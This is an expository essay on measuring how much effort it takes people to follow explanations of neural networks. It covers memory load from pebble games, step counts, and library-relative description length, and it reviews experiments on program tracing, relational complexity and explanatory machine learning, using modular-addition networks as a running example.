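Marchal credits Sethi and Ullman with a simple rule for finding the best order for trees like this one, which is to finish one branch before starting another and to begin with the most demanding. Suppose one branch needs five places in memory and the other needs three. A reader who starts with the more demanding branch never needs more than five, because only its result has to be remembered during the other branch. Starting with the less demanding branch raises the peak to six. Most textbooks don't put the hardest part first, but an author who wants to spare readers' memory probably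 should.

The rule doesn't work when several later steps use the same result. Nordström notes that finding the minimum for an arbitrary graph is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This may not matter much for explanations small enough for a person to read, since a computer could often try the possible orders.

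Minimising peak load alone can be a bad idea, though. Van Emde Boas and van Leeuwen constructed graphs that a player with one more pebble than the minimum can finish by computing each value once. With only the minimum, the player must repeatedly discard and recompute values, and the number of moves grows exponentially.

Short explanations can also have a high peak load. In *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution*, Nordström and Håstad (2008) picture a proof as lines on a blackboard, where the prover can erase lines but must derive each new one from those still there. Length is the number of distinct lines, and space is the largest number on the board at once. (They use "width" for the size of the largest line, so Gowers's width is closer to their space.) They found logical formulas of size n that a prover can refute in a number of lines proportional to n, but only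 by having a number proportional to √n on the board at some point.

### Tracing a program without paper

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) offers evidence on whether people behave like players of this game. It reports four experiments in which people had to remember the values in small programs, and in three of them also work out the results. The researchers recruited 15 people online for each experiment, all with basic Python programming skills, and told them not to use pen and paper. After removing people who did very badly, they had 15, 14, 12 and 14 participants.

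The first experiment tested memory alone. People saw ten pairs such as x = 4 for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable. They recalled 6.5 on average when the variables were letters and 7.2 when they were nouns, which is not a significant difference. Individual scores varied widely, and five of the 15 people averaged nine or better in both conditions. Both averages are well above Cowan's estimate of four, perhaps because people could rehearse the pairs.

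The second experiment added arithmetic. Each line of a program defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and people saw one line at a time and couldn't look back. On average they got to line 7.9 of 11 before making a mistake, which Crichton and colleagues convert to a capacity of 5.9 variables. Since this was not significantly lower than in the first experiment, they conclude that single-digit arithmetic doesn't reduce capacity. With so few people, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. The conversion also tends to overstate capacity, because it assumes that people were holding every earlier variable. Each line uses at most two, so someone who had forgotten a few could still get through by luck.

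Of the 101 errors, 53 were swaps, where the answer would have been right if one variable had had another's value. The other 48 were miscalculations. Swaps tended to come later, at a median of line 7, compared with line 3.5 for miscalculations. So people under load often seem to remember the values but forget which variable each belongs to. Some of the late swaps may be miscalculations, though, because with more variables in play, a wrong number is more likely to match a swap by accident. Readers of an explanation with twenty similar labels could make the same kind of swap without noticing.

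Crichton and colleagues also describe an older model by Graham Hitch, in which the probability of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since. This supports Hanna's point about time. In the tree of eight inputs, the reader holds an average of 3.1 values over the fifteen lines when going branch by branch and 5.2 when going level by level, so the order affects how long the reader must hold values as well as the most held at once.

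In the third experiment, the whole program was on the screen, but each expression was blurred until the reader pointed at it. Each program had seven lines, four with constants and three that combined two values. In 45% of trials, readers started at the top and worked down, which the team calls linear tracing. In the other 55%, they started at the last line and looked up whatever it needed, which the team calls on-demand tracing. Nine of the 12 participants used the same strategy at least 70% of the time. On-demand readers returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, mostly to the lines that combined values.

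These readers have to remember unfinished goals as well as values. Someone who starts from z = u − s and then looks for s has to remember the value of u and that z still has to be calculated. The pebble game counts the values but not the unfinished goals, so it underestimates the load on this reader. The team interprets the extra returns as failures of memory, but participants could look again by moving a mouse, so they may not have bothered to memorise the line.

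This experiment also tested the order of presentation by placing variables either as close as possible to the lines that used them or as far away as possible. The order made no significant difference to how often people went back. That counts against the claim that order matters, but the test was weak. For a balanced tree with four inputs, the two orders differ by only one value held in mind (four against five). People could also look back whenever they liked, and in more than half of the trials they ignored the printed order. Showing people a tree with eight or sixteen inputs one line at a time would test the claim better.

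The fourth experiment put each operation in a separate function and showed one function at a time. Linear and on-demand tracing were again about equally common, but the number of returns no longer differed significantly between them. Which strategy is easier on memory therefore seems to depend on the layout.

Crichton and colleagues suggest a measure computed from a program's text. A variable is "live" from its definition to its last use, and the score is the number of variables that are live at once. This score is nearly the pebble count for the order in which the program is printed. Some functions in Python's standard library have up to 18 variables live at once. The team did not test whether the score predicts readers' mistakes.

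### Holding four things and relating four things

Readers are limited in how many variables they can consider together, as well as in how many items they can remember. A person can remember four numbers without comparing them, but some problems require considering several variables at once because the effect of each depends on all the others.

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain, tested this with bar graphs. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, that is a two-way interaction, a difference between two differences. If the difference between flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and so on. Thirty academics and graduate students with experience of such graphs had to complete a verbal description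 to match the bars. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalls a comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance.

The experimenters kept the amount of material as equal as they could, for example by comparing one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars. The difficulty therefore came mainly from relating the variables rather than from the number of bars. This fits what Halford, Wilson and Phillips had argued in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), that capacity should be defined by the complexity of the relations a person can process rather than by the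 number of items, which Miller had counted.

Under the standard rules of the pebble game, a step with d inputs needs d + 1 pebbles, one for each input and one for the result. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (Papp, Sobczyk and Yzelman, 2025) studies steps that can absorb their inputs one at a time, as addition can. Such a step needs only two pebbles for any number of inputs. For a sum, one holds the running total and the other holds the next number.

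A reader can also multiply numbers one at a time, even though the effect of each factor depends on all the others. So a statistical interaction need not be hard to follow if the reader has a way to split it up. Halford's team deliberately chose problems that are difficult to split, and the limit of about four applies to what a person can relate at once. An effort measure should therefore record the largest number of inputs in any step that the reader can't split, separately from peak load. The limit may be lower than four for most readers, since these participants were unusually well trained.

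### Pen and paper

Readers can usually take notes and reread the explanation. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments would have been significantly different if people had been able to write things down. If notes remove the limit on memory, it isn't obvious why anyone should score an explanation by the most a reader must hold in mind at once.

Notes remove the limit on storage, but the reader then has to write values down and look them up again. Hong and Kung's red-blue pebble game, which Papp and colleagues build on, counts these steps. Red pebbles represent values in a small, fast memory, and blue pebbles represent values in an unlimited, slow one. The player can compute only with red pebbles, and each transfer of a value between the two memories adds one to the count. The game was meant for computers, but its two memories are a reasonable match for a reader's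 working memory and notes.

A reader who can hold only three values can work through the same eight-input tree by writing some values down. Going branch by branch, this reader has to write down three intermediate results and look up each one later, in addition to reading the inputs and recording the answer. Going level by level takes four notes and four look-ups. A reader who can hold five values needs no notes when going branch by branch. The order still matters with paper, but much less than without it.

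*On the Hardness of Red-Blue Pebble Games* (2020) reports that moving values between the two memories is often the bottleneck for computers. How much a look-up slows people down is less certain. In the alien experiments, readers were 8 to 15 seconds faster when they didn't have to find a definition elsewhere on the same screen. That difference can include more than one look-up, but it suggests that look-ups take readers substantial time.

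Having the information on paper helps less with interactions. Halford's participants could look at the graphs while they worked, and still did no better than chance on five variables. A reader could copy out all 32 bars of a five-way interaction without seeing how they are related. A procedure would help, such as subtracting the bars in pairs, writing down the 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs, and repeating until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers, so the reader avoids the limit on relating variables by doing many more steps.

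### Modular addition and circuit diagrams

Two of the three accounts of the network that adds modulo 113 have a low peak load of at most three items, not counting any carrying in the addition. With the table, the reader holds a and b until they find the entry. With "add and wrap round", the reader holds a, b and their sum, then the sum, 113 and the answer.

The load of the cosine formula depends on the order of work. Going candidate by candidate, a reader has to keep track of

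- a + b,
- the current candidate,
- the place in the list of frequencies,
- the running total,
- the term just calculated,
- the best total so far, and
- the candidate it belonged to.

That makes seven items. A reader who goes frequency by frequency instead works out the first term for all 113 candidates before starting on the second, and so must keep 113 partial totals. Both orders use the same formula and the same 565 cosines. Even seven items is more than Crichton's participants managed to hold while calculating, and their numbers were much simpler than a score such as 0.998.

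Extra frequencies don't increase the most a reader must hold in mind at once, because the reader can add the terms one at a time. McCracken and colleagues mention that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks, and eight need no more memory than three. The same is true of a finer-grained account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), in which each neuron's output acts as a biased vote and the network sums the votes. Following every vote would take very long, but the reader can keep the memory load small by keeping a running total for each candidate.

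The proposed intermediate steps differ more. The Clock uses identities for the cosine and sine of x + y, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) also applies to a network that multiplies. Both identities use cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. A reader who reads each of these only once has to hold at least six values at some point. In the Pizza account, the reader adds the two cosines and then the two sines, which requires holding four values.

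However, these counts apply only to a reader who holds each sine and cosine as a separate item. A reader who can picture the Clock as turning a point around a circle, as in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), holds two angles and their sum, which is three items instead of six. So the Clock can be harder or easier to hold in mind than the Pizza, depending on how the reader groups the items.

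A circuit diagram is already a graph, so the pebble game applies to it almost directly. But a diagram has no fixed reading order, so its peak load depends on which order the scorer chooses. The scorer could use the order of the accompanying text, or the order with the lowest peak load, which assumes the reader can find it.

The number of arrows into a node matters too. A node with twelve inputs that the reader must consider together needs thirteen places, far more than Halford's participants could manage. If the reader can keep a running total, adding the twelve contributions one by one, two places are enough. This is possible for many units in a network because they start by adding up weighted inputs. But a label such as "legal text, unless a character in a novel is quoting it" may rule out a running total, because the reader then has to judge the conditions together.

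None of these experiments used a circuit diagram. Program tracing is probably the closest task, but its values were small whole numbers and each line specified an exact operation. Activations are long decimals, and diagrams often leave the operation vague. For now, pebble counts are safer for comparing layouts of one circuit than for predicting when a reader will lose track.

In a transformer, later layers can use the output of any earlier layer, so a diagram may have arrows that run from the first layer to the last. The reader has to remember the value each of these arrows carries, or go back for it, while working through the layers in between. With five such arrows, most readers would have no working memory left for the middle of the diagram.

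## How many steps a reader must work through

An explanation that puts little load on memory can still take a long time to work through, just as adding up fifty prices on a receipt does. The step count measures this work by counting the elementary operations a reader carries out in the simulation task. In this task, the reader gets an input and an explanation and must predict the network's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) traces the task to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, and notes that it becomes trivial if the explanation reveals the output.

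### One input, the average and the worst case

The number of steps usually depends on the input. Slack, Friedler and colleagues illustrate this in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) with a decision tree, a flow chart in which each question about the input leads to another question or to an answer. One of their inputs takes five questions and 17 operations, while another takes ten questions and 32 operations. Each question takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and choosing a branch), and the answer takes two more.

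A single number for the whole explanation therefore has to be an average or a maximum. The average depends on how often each input comes up. Suppose a tree needs one question for 99 inputs in 100 and fifty questions for the rest. It averages about 1.5 questions, which is a fair description for someone making routine predictions. The maximum of fifty is more relevant to someone checking whether the network is safe on unusual inputs, because a tired reader will give up on the inputs that need fifty questions.

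### What counts as one step?

Slack and colleagues counted steps by running the models as Python programs and recording every operation. A person looking at a tree diagram can see that a path has ended without making a separate check, so it would be just as reasonable to count one step per question, which gives 5 and 10 instead of 17 and 32. The choice of method hardly matters when comparing two trees, but it matters a lot when comparing a tree with an equation, because counting by question cuts the tree's total by about two thirds and may not change the equation's.

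One way to settle this is to measure how long each kind of operation takes people. In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) taught seven adults six rules for choosing between job candidates. Under the most laborious rule, the person multiplies a candidate's score on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the products and picks the candidate with the highest total. With four candidates and three attributes, this takes 24 readings, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons. Each number stayed hidden until the participant moved a mouse to it, and only the number the rule required next would open, so the researchers knew fairly precisely which steps each person had taken.

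Counting every operation as one step explained 75% of the variance in response times, no more than counting only how many numbers people read. Giving each kind of operation its own weight raised this to 84%. The estimates were 2.2 seconds to multiply, 1.2 to read a number and 0.8 to add. Comparing and eliminating nearly always went together, so their separate estimates mean little. The weights differed significantly between people but not between rules, and letting them vary by person raised the figure to 90%. Weights taken from earlier studies of other tasks explained 81%, almost as much as the fitted ones.

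So it is reasonable to use one set of weights for different explanations, but not to assume that it suits every reader. But there were only seven participants, and they always knew what to do next, while someone following an explanation often has to work that out. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since the correlation between people's response times and their own ratings of effort was only 0.29.

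### Running small models by hand

Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations in a model predicts how well people can simulate it. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person ran a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability) and a very small neural network. The models were trained on invented data, so knowledge of the subject couldn't help. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet one operation at a time. They then answered a "what if" question about a slightly different input. They could still see their earlier working, but had no new blanks to fill in.

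| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each task and about 25% on both. People took clearly longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Slack and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as operations increase, but within a single type of model they found this clearly only for trees. Different types of model also use different kinds of operations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number. People regularly failed on models with more than 100 operations, but all of these were neural networks, so this study can't show whether a tree of the same size would be as hard. In the alien experiments, too, complexity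 slowed people down much more reliably than it caused errors.

### The cognitive window

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) presents the most fully developed proposal for an effort measure based on steps. The team's program, MIPlain, learns to win at noughts and crosses and expresses its strategy as logical rules, which the team turned into text and pictures for human players. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

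The cost of a rule starts with its terms. A variable costs 1, and so does a final "true" or "false". A constant costs the number of characters in it. A statement Q about some terms costs 1 plus the cost of the terms:

$$C(Q(T_1, T_2, \ldots)) = 1 + C(T_1) + C(T_2) + \cdots$$

A board is a statement about nine squares, each marked x, o or e (for empty), so it costs 10. The cost of using a program P to answer a question q is then the sum over S(P, q), which is everything evaluated on the way to the answer:

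$$\mathrm{Cog}(P, q) = \sum_{t \in S(P,q)} C(t)$$

Ai and colleagues work this out for a player who looks for one legal move from a given board.

| What the player evaluates | Cost |
|---|---|
| move(board, S), where S is the unknown next board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| move(board, new board) | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| true | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

Thirty of the 34 points come from writing out a board three times, although only one square changes. For a player who sees each position as a single chunk, the total would be 7. The rules also understate some work, because the cost of a basic operation leaves out the steps needed to carry it out. Checking that X has two pairs on a board costs 13, only slightly more than the board itself, even though the player may need to look along eight lines. Ai and colleagues justify their measure by the limits of working memory, but the formula adds up the costs over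 the whole run, so it is a weighted step count and does not measure peak load.

They conjecture that an explanation helps only if it falls inside a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One limits how large a theory people can learn. They picture learners as searching through possible theories, each made up of clauses (single rules). A clause follows one of m templates, with a conclusion and up to j conditions, and each of these 1 + j slots holds one of p predicates. That allows m × p^(1+j) different clauses. If n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can understand, the bound is

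$$B = m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

The game's four templates, two predicates and two conditions allow 32 possible clauses, and n = 4 gives about a million theories. An explanation drawn from a larger space than B should do harm, meaning that people who study it perform worse than people who taught themselves from examples. Since m, p and j are the same on both sides, the comparison depends only on whether the theory has more than n clauses.

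The other bound is on the work of applying an explanation. An explanation should help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly with the fewest basic operations that suffice. For noughts and crosses, these operations are making a legal move and recognising a win. The rule for winning in one move is to make a move that wins, so it saves no work. The rules for longer wins use pairs to avoid some of the looking ahead, so they take less work than the direct solution.

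### Noughts and crosses in disguise

Ai and colleagues first tested the explanations with noughts and crosses, on undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. They found no consistent effect, and suggest this was because the adults already knew the game while the pupils were overwhelmed. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players occupy territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. It has the same winning lines as noughts and crosses, but most people don't notice this.

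Players answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. Each set had five questions on positions they could win in one move, five on two-move wins and five on three-move wins. During training everyone saw the correct answers, but only one group also got explanations. The team selected 58 of 90 online workers, 29 per group, who had middling scores before training. The group with explanations did better than the group without them on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but no better on one-move wins. On three-move wins, its performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005).

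This is the pattern the window predicts, but the evidence is modest. Choosing people by their earlier scores was reasonable, since it left out those who had nothing to learn and those who were struggling with the interface, without favouring either group. But it limits the result to middling players. Correcting for the three kinds of question would raise the p-value for the benefit from 0.028 to 0.084 and for the harm from 0.005 to 0.015, so the harm has better support. Even so, the wording suggests that the team measured harm against the group's own earlier score, whereas their definition requires a comparison with the self-taught group. A parallel trial with students in Bamberg had two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to show anything.

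The larger problem is that the team set the learning bound after seeing the data. They chose n = 2 for the online workers and n = 4 for the students, based on how many parts of the three-move strategy participants could describe in writing after the test. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, more than either bound, so they counted the drop in performance as confirmation. They would have reached the same conclusion with any n from two to six. The results also fit a simpler account, that easy questions leave little room for improvement and long explanations confuse people. A real test would fix n with one group of readers and use it to predict which explanations harm another group.

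A later trial only partly supports the idea. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the most informative test. The 144 people analysed learned either from examples alone, with explanations written by language models, or with brief explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the brief explanations beat both alternatives on circuits (p = 0.046 and 0.038), although language models used as judges had rated the longer ones higher. This fits the view that an explanation can take more effort than it saves, but the explanations differed in style as well as length, and the team looked at several subgroups.

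### Does a reader need to simulate at all?

A person can fill in every line of a worksheet correctly without understanding anything. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people simulated the neural network better than chance, but when one input changed slightly, their answers were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. With decision trees they did equally well on both tasks and needed much less time for the "what if" question, so they evidently didn't repeat all the steps. (In the alien experiments, where people hadn't already worked out the original answer, such questions were the slower ones.)

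*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. Its participants predicted an AI system's decisions on 20 new cases, with no prior knowledge to help them. The study assumed that nobody could do better than chance without grasping some of the system's rule. This assumption is plausible when people have to work out the rule themselves, but much less so when they have a worksheet.

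A low step count doesn't guarantee that people can simulate a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, they predicted its output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference. This was true even of a linear model, which adds up one weight per word. This takes few steps, but participants had probably learned too few of the weights to do it.

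The deeper objection to step counts is that people also understand a result by seeing why it must hold. They can see that two odd numbers always add up to an even number without checking thousands of pairs, because each odd number is one more than an even number. This argument covers every pair, so the effort of following it doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues made a similar comparison for neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy. The direct way is to run a network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. The alternative is to reason from the network's mechanism, which attends far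 more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Understanding the mechanism replaces most of the simulation, but the guarantee gets weaker because the weights also contain irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover, and a shorter proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty when they explained the Pizza network as numerical integration. The approximation is off by only 3 to 5%, but without checking each input, they could prove only that the error is below 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency.

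These are operations for a computer, and even two million would be far too many for a person. Still, the results suggest a way to handle the objection when measuring human effort, which is to count the steps of the argument that answers the reader's question. That argument may be a simulation if the reader wants to know what the network will do on one input, but a short general argument may be enough to explain why the network is usually right. Simulation is still needed as a check, because a reader who predicts that an average network will copy the largest number would be wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

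### Counting the steps in modular addition

For the network that adds modulo 113, a reader can work through two of the three accounts in three steps or fewer. Using the table takes three steps. "Add and wrap round" takes an addition, a comparison and, for 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs, a subtraction, for an average of 2.5 steps.

The cosine formula takes about a thousand times as many steps, assuming the reader has a printed table of cosines and goes through all 113 candidates.

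| Operation | Times needed for one answer |
|---|---|
| Add a and b, then subtract each candidate c | 114 |
| Multiply by a frequency | 565 |
| Find the remainder on division by 113 | 565 |
| Look up the cosine | 565 |
| Multiply by the fitted weight | 565 |
| Add the terms for each candidate | 452 |
| Compare totals | 112 |
| Total | 2,938 |

The average and worst cases are the same here because every pair requires the same operations. At the speeds Bettman and colleagues measured, the 1,130 multiplications alone would take 42 minutes, and their participants were multiplying small whole numbers, not decimals. Without the printed table, each cosine would take many steps instead of one.

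These figures describe only one way of using the formula. The score depends only on a + b − c, which has 113 possible values after wrapping round. A reader who wants the answers for all 12,769 pairs can therefore calculate 565 cosines once and reuse them, instead of calculating 7.2 million.

A reader can also find a single answer by a shortcut that follows from McCracken and colleagues' interpretation of these networks. On their account, each group of neurons responds to a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and the network combines these sets to find it, roughly as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A reader can imitate this by dropping every candidate whose cosine is negative, one frequency at a time. Taking the frequencies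 in the order 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cuts the 113 candidates to 57, 27, 13, 5 and finally 1, which is always the right answer. This takes 215 cosines instead of 565. The reader needs only their signs, which follow from the remainders, so the shortcut requires neither the cosine table nor the fitted weights, but it doesn't give the scores.

The number of steps also depends on which operations the reader can treat as basic. *The Discrete-Log Clock* is about networks that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found that these networks seem to use every available frequency, which for 113 would mean 56 cosines per candidate. Replacing each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number, turns multiplication into addition, and a few frequencies are then enough. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product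 is 3⁵, which is 5. The calculation is then short, but a reader who doesn't have a table of these logarithms must build one first.

A reader can see why the cosine formula gives the right answer the highest score without calculating any cosines. When c is right, every cosine equals 1. When c is wrong, a + b − c isn't a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime, multiplying a + b − c by a frequency between 1 and 112 doesn't produce a multiple of 113 either, so every cosine is below 1. As long as the fitted weights are positive, the right candidate therefore has the highest score for all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues describe this as waves that reinforce one another at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. The argument takes four or five steps, fewer than calculating one candidate's score. It proves which candidate scores highest under the formula, but not by how much, and it doesn't cover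 the 5% of the variance in the network's scores that the formula leaves unexplained.

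## Abstractions a reader already knows or can reuse

The length of an explanation, like its number of steps, depends on what the reader already knows. An effort measure can account for this by specifying the reader's library (the concepts the reader can use by name) and counting the definitions of any other concepts the explanation uses toward the effort.

### Length relative to a library

Let B be the reader's library and E an explanation. The library-relative cost of E is the length of its text plus the length of the definitions the reader lacks:

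$$L(E \mid B) = |E| + \sum_{t \in N} |\mathrm{def}(t)|$$

N contains every term outside B that appears in the text or in a definition the text relies on. Each definition counts once, however often the explanation uses the term.

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) gives an example from research on how infants find words in continuous speech. A learner hears "thedogbitesthedog" and needs a lexicon to write it with. In a simplified version of one model, a lexicon's score is the number of words in it, plus the number of letters in those words, plus the number of words in the sentence. The first three rows below are Endress's, and the last applies the same rule to the real English words.

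| Lexicon | Words stored | Letters stored | Words in the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine single letters | 9 | 9 | 17 | 35 |
| The whole string | 1 | 17 | 1 | 19 |
| bites, thedog | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| the, dog, bites | 3 | 11 | 5 | 19 |

The lowest-cost lexicon contains "thedog", which no English speaker would list as a word. A lexicon of the real words does no better than storing the whole string, because one short sentence reuses them too little. The ranking changes for a reader who already knows "the", "dog" and "bites". The ordinary sentence then costs 5, and the version with "thedog" costs 10 because it needs a new six-letter entry (1 + 6 + 3). So the library that compresses a text best may not be the one with the lowest cost for a particular reader.

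### When a new definition pays

Authors can also extend the reader's library by defining a term. Suppose a phrase of s symbols comes up n times, and the author could replace it with a name of r symbols after a definition of d symbols. Writing the phrase out every time takes ns symbols, and using the name takes d + nr. The definition therefore pays if

$$n(s - r) > d$$

Suppose a phrase is s = 20 symbols long, its name is r = 2 and its definition is d = 25. The definition is longer than the phrase because it also has to introduce the name. Each use of the name saves 18 symbols, so two uses save 36, which is more than the 25 the definition adds.

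This counts only what the author writes. The reader also has to learn the name. If that takes as much effort as reading another 60 symbols, the definition has to save more than 85 symbols, which takes five uses.

| Uses | Phrase written out | With a definition | With a definition and a learning cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | 87 |
| 2 | 40 | 29 | 89 |
| 3 | 60 | 31 | 91 |
| 4 | 80 | 33 | 93 |
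| 5 | 100 | 35 | 95 |

The 60 is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out how to convert the seconds measured in the alien experiments into symbols.

Counting the learning cost only once also assumes that the reader remembers the name afterwards. A reader who has to look it up every time spends some extra effort q on each use, so the definition saves effort only if n(s − r − q) > d. With q = 10, that takes four uses. With q = 18 or more, the definition never saves effort, however often the name comes up. Readers in the alien experiments may have been in that position.

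Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a more general form of the rule, which they take from a program called Stitch. The utility of an abstraction A for a collection of definitions P is

$$U(A) = \mathrm{cost}(P) - \mathrm{cost}(A) - \mathrm{cost}(P \text{ rewritten using } A)$$

With the numbers above, the utility is ns − d − nr, so requiring it to be positive gives the same condition. The general form also covers definitions with blanks to fill in, where some uses save more than others.

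Barkeshli and colleagues mention two other costs of abstractions. Someone has to remember them, and each one adds to the choices at every step of a search. The second mainly affects people looking for a proof or an explanation, because a reader following a finished one doesn't have to choose.

### Programs that build a library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves programming tasks, finds fragments that its solutions share, and turns the useful ones into new functions. The system chooses the library of functions that minimises the combined description length of the library and the solutions written with it. This is close to the two-part code, with the library as part of the hypothesis.

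One of DreamCoder's 109 list-processing tasks was to sort a list of numbers. The solution takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with only the functions the system started with. The system found the short version in under ten minutes, whereas Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the long one by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Search time grows roughly as the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A library shortens the program but adds choices at each step, and here the shorter length reduced search time far more than the added choices increased it.

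The short program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It uses a function for the nth largest element, which is built on other learned functions, four layers deep. Five calls to this function are easy to read because people already have the idea of "the third largest". If the system had learned a function with no everyday counterpart, the program could have been just as short but much harder to follow. Later systems partly address this. According to *VeriBase* (2026), LILO automatically documents its learned functions and uses a language model to help write programs, and other systems build libraries of proven lemmas instead of functions.

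DreamCoder chooses definitions that suit tasks it has already solved. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Sixty people built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from simple shapes and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later. In one experiment, each target extended an earlier one, so past targets were a good guide to which helpers would be useful. In the other, targets came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and people did best if they saved this part before they had used it much.

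Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers for the tasks they expect, which models that compress only past tasks can't explain. The analysis pools the helpers that people saved most often, so it reflects the group's common choices more than any one person's. The theory also doesn't explain how people predict the next task.

If they are right, n in the break-even rule is a forecast of how many times the reader will encounter the term, in this explanation and in later ones. A term that appears once in an explanation can be worth learning for someone who expects to read about ten more networks of the same kind, but not for someone who will read only this explanation.

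### Reuse in a library of mathematics

Mathematics shows how far reuse can go. MathLib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version with about 464,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems.

They measured three things about each entry. Its depth is the number of layers of definition between it and Lean's primitives, along the longest path. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in the entry as written, where a reference to another entry counts as it appears on the page. Its unwrapped length is the number of primitives left after replacing every reference by its definition, and every reference in that definition, all the way down. If entry u refers w₁ times to entry v₁, w₂ times to v₂ and so on, its unwrapped length is

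$$|u| = \sum_i w_i\,|v_i|$$

The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at depths from 0 to 300, apart from a few outliers. The median unwrapped length about doubles with each layer. The largest unwrapped length is about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives, for a theorem in algebraic geometry whose proof, according to Barkeshli and colleagues, takes about 600 lines.

An entry of 100 tokens is only twice as long, when unwrapped, as one a layer below, probably because most of its references go to much shallower material. For example, the length would double if the entry mentioned the layer just below twice and otherwise used only short concepts.

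These results show that mathematicians reuse definitions on an enormous scale, and that new entries don't get much longer as the subject builds up. They don't show that a deep entry is as easy to read as a shallow one, since Aksenov and colleagues counted tokens and didn't test readers. Some of the shortest entries abbreviate something huge, such as one with 7 tokens that unwraps to 10⁴⁸ primitives. Lean also has one-token commands that simplify an expression using whatever known facts apply, and a reader who wants to know why the step works may have to find those facts. The steady length may even be a matter of style, because people who write libraries tend to break up long entries.

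Unwrapped length is also a poor estimate of a newcomer's work, because it counts a definition again at every use. Suppose 10 is defined as ten ones, 100 as ten tens, and so on up to 10¹⁰⁰. Someone who already knows 10⁹⁹ reads ten symbols to learn 10¹⁰⁰, while a newcomer reads all hundred definitions, or 1,000 symbols. The library-relative cost gives either number, depending on which definitions the library already contains. The unwrapped length is 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which only someone who could reuse no definitions would have to read.

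The same correction makes MathLib look more manageable. If an entry averages about 100 tokens, the whole library has about 46 million, far fewer than 10¹⁰⁴. Reading it at one token a second would still take a year and a half without sleep.

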